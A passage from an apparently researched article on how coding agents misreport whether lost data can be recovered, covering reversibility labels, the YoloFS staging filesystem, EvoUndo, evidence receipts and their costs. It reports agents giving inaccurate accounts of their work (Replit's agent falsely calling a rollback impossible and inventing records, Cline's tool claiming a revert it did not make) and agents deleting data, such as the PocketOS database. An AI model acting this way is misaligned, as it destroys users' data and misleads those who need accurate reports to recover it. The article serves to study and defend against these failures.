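If a tool edits a file and then pushes it to a server, the edit can be undone but the push cannot, so the whole tool is irreversible. A developer may declare a tool less reversible than its effects allow, but L3M will not start if the developer declares it more reversible, so no agent can repeat the false claim.

The ceilings are still declarations by L3M's developers. For file edits, they have proved that the undo restores the old contents, assuming that git's storage returns what it was given, but those contents last only until git's clean-up removes them. L3M also has a "tame" category of actions that need no review. It includes pushes to servers that a person has approved, which nobody can undo, so treating "tame" as "reversible" would give false reassurance.

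These labels mainly keep agents from falsely reporting, before they act, that an action can be undone. After a mistake, the labels can even encourage false reports of permanent loss. The registry treats every unrecognized tool as R4, which is a good reason to ask before running the tool but isn't evidence that the data is gone. An agent that cited the label after a deletion would make the same error as one that relied on Railway's documentation.

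### Recording what a command changed

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that sends every change made by the agent's commands to a separate staging area instead of trying to predict what a command will do. The agent sees its changes as if they were real, but the user's files stay as they were until the user commits the changes, which the agent cannot do. After each command, YoloFS also takes a snapshot and lists the files that the command created, modified, deleted or renamed.

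In one test, the agent ran a linter, a program that is supposed to check code for errors, but this one secretly deleted source files:

1. The agent runs the linter, and YoloFS records the deletions in the staging area.
2. YoloFS takes a snapshot and reports that two files are gone.
3. The agent reasons that a linter shouldn't delete files.
4. It returns to the previous snapshot, and both files are back.

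Returning to a snapshot doesn't erase what came after it, so the agent can also reverse a mistaken undo.

Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, 11 tasks with hidden damage like this. Without YoloFS, it let the damage happen in ten of them. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight without any instruction to look for it. In the other three it saw the changes and accepted them:

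- A deployment script copied the source code elsewhere and deleted the original folder. The agent noticed the deletion but thought it was normal for a deployment.
- An installer replaced the project's settings with production defaults, which the agent considered "safe and expected for a dependency installation".
- A program that was supposed to fix configuration files reset two of them, and the agent took the new contents for corrections.

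The changes were still in the staging area in all three cases, so a user could have rejected them. The test used an automated driver instead of real users, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have. The projects were also tiny, at 10 to 41 lines of code, and a real command might produce a list of thousands of changed files. An agent can still report a deletion accurately without recognizing it as harmful. In the deployment case, the agent had the information that the folder was gone and a snapshot to restore it from, which is enough to answer a user's question about recovery.

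On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. Users had to step in an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 without it. Codex did about as well without YoloFS, with a 100% success rate and an average of 0.4 user interventions per task.

For local files, this approach can help prevent all three kinds of false report. An agent inclined to declare a file lost can see a list of snapshots. If an agent falsely claims to have reverted a file, the file still appears as modified in the user's review. The file that Cline's editing tool emptied and reported as reverted would also appear as modified, provided the edit went through YoloFS. The protection ends when the user commits, because YoloFS then replaces the old contents with the new.

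*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain et al., 2026) applies a similar check to agents that modify their own harness. The agent has to list what its change will affect and supply a way to reverse it. A verifier compares the list with the effects it observes. When the researchers deliberately left an effect off each of 300 lists, the verifier caught every omission. It raised no false alarms on 300 complete lists.

The verifier also tries the change and its reversal from many starting states. Suppose an agent raises a timeout to 60 seconds and proposes to reverse this by setting it to 30. That works only if the timeout was 30 before, so the recovery program has to save the old value first. In 600 tasks, 478 changes did what the task required, but 197 of those failed the recovery test.

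A reference program could reverse only 48 of those 197 changes with the recovery commands available at first. After the researchers added commands for other parts of the harness, such as files and network connections, it could reverse 191. An agent that had called all 197 changes irreversible after the first attempts failed would have been wrong about nearly all of them. The experiment used a simulated harness, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

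### What a local filesystem cannot cover

YoloFS would not have saved the PocketOS database, because the agent deleted it with a request to Railway's API, which changed nothing on the local disk. The same limit applies to any hosted database, cloud service or sent message. YoloFS also can't undo the reading of a password, so it can ask the user before it lets a command open a sensitive file. It runs only on Linux. Gupta's files and the drives that users accused Antigravity's agent of wiping were on Windows machines, and the Davidovs' photographs were on a Mac.

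According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that returns to a checkpoint may repeat actions that have already affected the outside world, unless the harness keeps a record of them. For instance, if the checkpoint dates from before a payment, the agent could pay again. Some experimental systems store a compensating action for each remote change and run it during a rollback. This works only if such an action exists and succeeds, so a report of a completed rollback needs evidence from the remote service as well as the local disk.

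### What a supported report must contain

After data is lost, the user needs to know about a particular copy of it. A well-supported claim that data is recoverable has five parts, each of which would have prevented an error described earlier.

| Part | Evidence | Error it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The copy found | Its name and the place where the agent saw it | Replit's agent declaring all versions destroyed |
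| Its date | A timestamp, compared with the time of the damage | Claude Code bringing back old files as a recovery |
| Who can restore it | The permission, button or support team required | "I can't restore it" becoming "nobody can" |
| Until when | The retention deadline, or a statement that it is unknown | A Railway customer missing the 48-hour window |
| Whether anyone tested a restore | What somebody opened, compared or counted | A recovery program listing photographs that contain only zeros |

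The evidence has to support the result the agent claims, because an operation can succeed without producing that result, as in the misdirected push that Yang and colleagues describe. A log entry for a restore command shows only that the command ran, so the agent needs to check the file's contents afterwards.

The evidence must also be about the specific thing the agent's action would affect. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wants to refund one charge but has looked up another. Even if the amounts match, the lookup doesn't justify the refund. Similarly, a recent backup of a test database is no evidence that anyone can restore the live one.

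Claims that no copy exists are harder to support. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system in which an absence marker identifies a tool or piece of information for the checker to look for, but doesn't prove that it is missing. An agent can similarly list the places it searched and say that it found no backup there. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), a method for checking evaluations of agents, allows for cases where the available evidence justifies no conclusion. An agent that can't see whether a hosting provider keeps internal copies can likewise say that it doesn't know if any exist.

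Suppose that Lemkin's agent, instead of telling him that a rollback was impossible, had opened the checkpoint list and found a state saved at 16:10 on 17 July, some hours before the deletion (the times are invented). It could then have written:

> I deleted the contacts from this app's database at about 21:40 on 17 July. The checkpoint list shows a saved state from 16:10 that day. I opened a preview of it and counted 1,206 executives, but I have not run the rollback. You can restore the saved state yourself with the rollback button, probably until about 16:10 on 24 July. This will also remove everything either of us changed after 16:10 on 17 July.

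Testing with the preview carries little risk because it doesn't change the live database. If the agent had no access to the list, it should have said so and asked Lemkin to open it before he rebuilt anything.

A model can invent a timestamp as easily as a verdict, so the harness should fill in these details from tool output or check them against it. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give each claim a receipt that links it to an exact passage in a source, the version of that source and the sequence of actions that led to the claim. Their checks caught 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to swap in a passage, version or action record from elsewhere. Such a receipt should reveal when an agent has cited last month's list of backups as today's.

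A valid receipt doesn't prove that the passage supports the claim. In 16 trials, the researchers wrote claims to fool a simple word-matching test, and all 16 passed. A stricter test still accepted about 7% of the unsupported claims in a separate set. The receipts also depend on the log being accurate, so Cline's false message about a revert could have received a valid one. FaithDetector has the same limitation.

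With that exception, evidence-bound reports can prevent all three kinds of false report, including false claims that hosted data, which YoloFS can't observe, is permanently lost.

### Costs and objections

These checks take time and attention. Waghmare and Sufi applied their policy to 1,209 recorded runs that involved no attack, and it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. A simpler rule that asked before every write would have asked 1,895 times, so the finer labels didn't reduce the interruptions. Frequent prompts can also defeat their purpose. Zhong and colleagues count automatic approval among the causes in 80 of their 290 reports and attribute it to users' fatigue with constant requests.

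The other measures take less time. When Zhong and colleagues built and edited the Linux kernel on YoloFS, the filesystem was as fast as an ordinary one except for an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. Hu and colleagues created and checked a receipt in about two milliseconds, though confirming it by rerunning the agent's whole task took almost 17 seconds. The slowest part of an evidence-bound report is likely to be the test restore, which could take hours for a large database. An agent can instead open a few records and say that it checked only those. It needs to check only when something has gone wrong or when it is about to promise that an action can be undone.

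Wrong labels are a more serious problem for the registry, and some tools may not have a single right label. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a rich editor was lost in all three. They tested Safari by a different method, so the browser may not be the only reason for the difference. The registry, however, gives closing a tab the same class every time.

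Waghmare and Sufi reply that explicit labels are useful because people can test and correct them, as their own merge experiment shows. That is a fair reason to write the labels down, but the current ones aren't reliable enough to tell a user that no backup is necessary, and Waghmare and Sufi don't claim otherwise. For now, the labels are better used to decide when an agent should stop and ask.

Even when an agent's report is correct, restoring a file can do harm if somebody has done more work since. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file, using four files for each situation. A three-way merge compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only the agent's change.

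| What a colleague did after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | File restored | File restored | File restored |
| Edited another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | No restore; work kept | Agent's edit removed; work kept |
| Edited the same line | Colleague's work lost | No restore; work kept | No restore; work kept |

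In a similar test with SQLite, the agent created a table, someone else added a row, and the undo deleted the table. The database then matched the saved copy of its original state exactly, so a check that only compared the two would have passed, even though the other person's row was gone. The error was different in Git, where the undo removed the latest commit, which was a colleague's, and left the agent's in place.

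A guard that checks for newer changes prevented these losses by blocking the restore, which leaves the decision to a person. The report should therefore also state what has changed since the copy was made, as the rewritten Replit message does. These experiments made the changes one after another, so they don't show whether a guard would detect an edit made during the restore.

Finally, a detailed report might lead people to stop checking. A list of dates and record counts could raise users' confidence without improving their judgement, as longer explanations did in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. The count of 1,206 executives in the rewritten message is a real observation, but it doesn't show that they were all real people, and the agent had been inventing records that week. Nobody appears to have tested whether users make better decisions with reports like this.

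Having the agent state what it did not check helps somewhat, as does having the harness supply the facts, but keeping a copy that the agent can't alter is more dependable. Vanlightly recommends read-only backups and recovery systems that work independently of the agent. At PocketOS, a recent backup stored under separate credentials would have survived the deletion, and Crane could have restored it on Friday regardless of what he heard from the agent or Railway's staff or read in the documentation.
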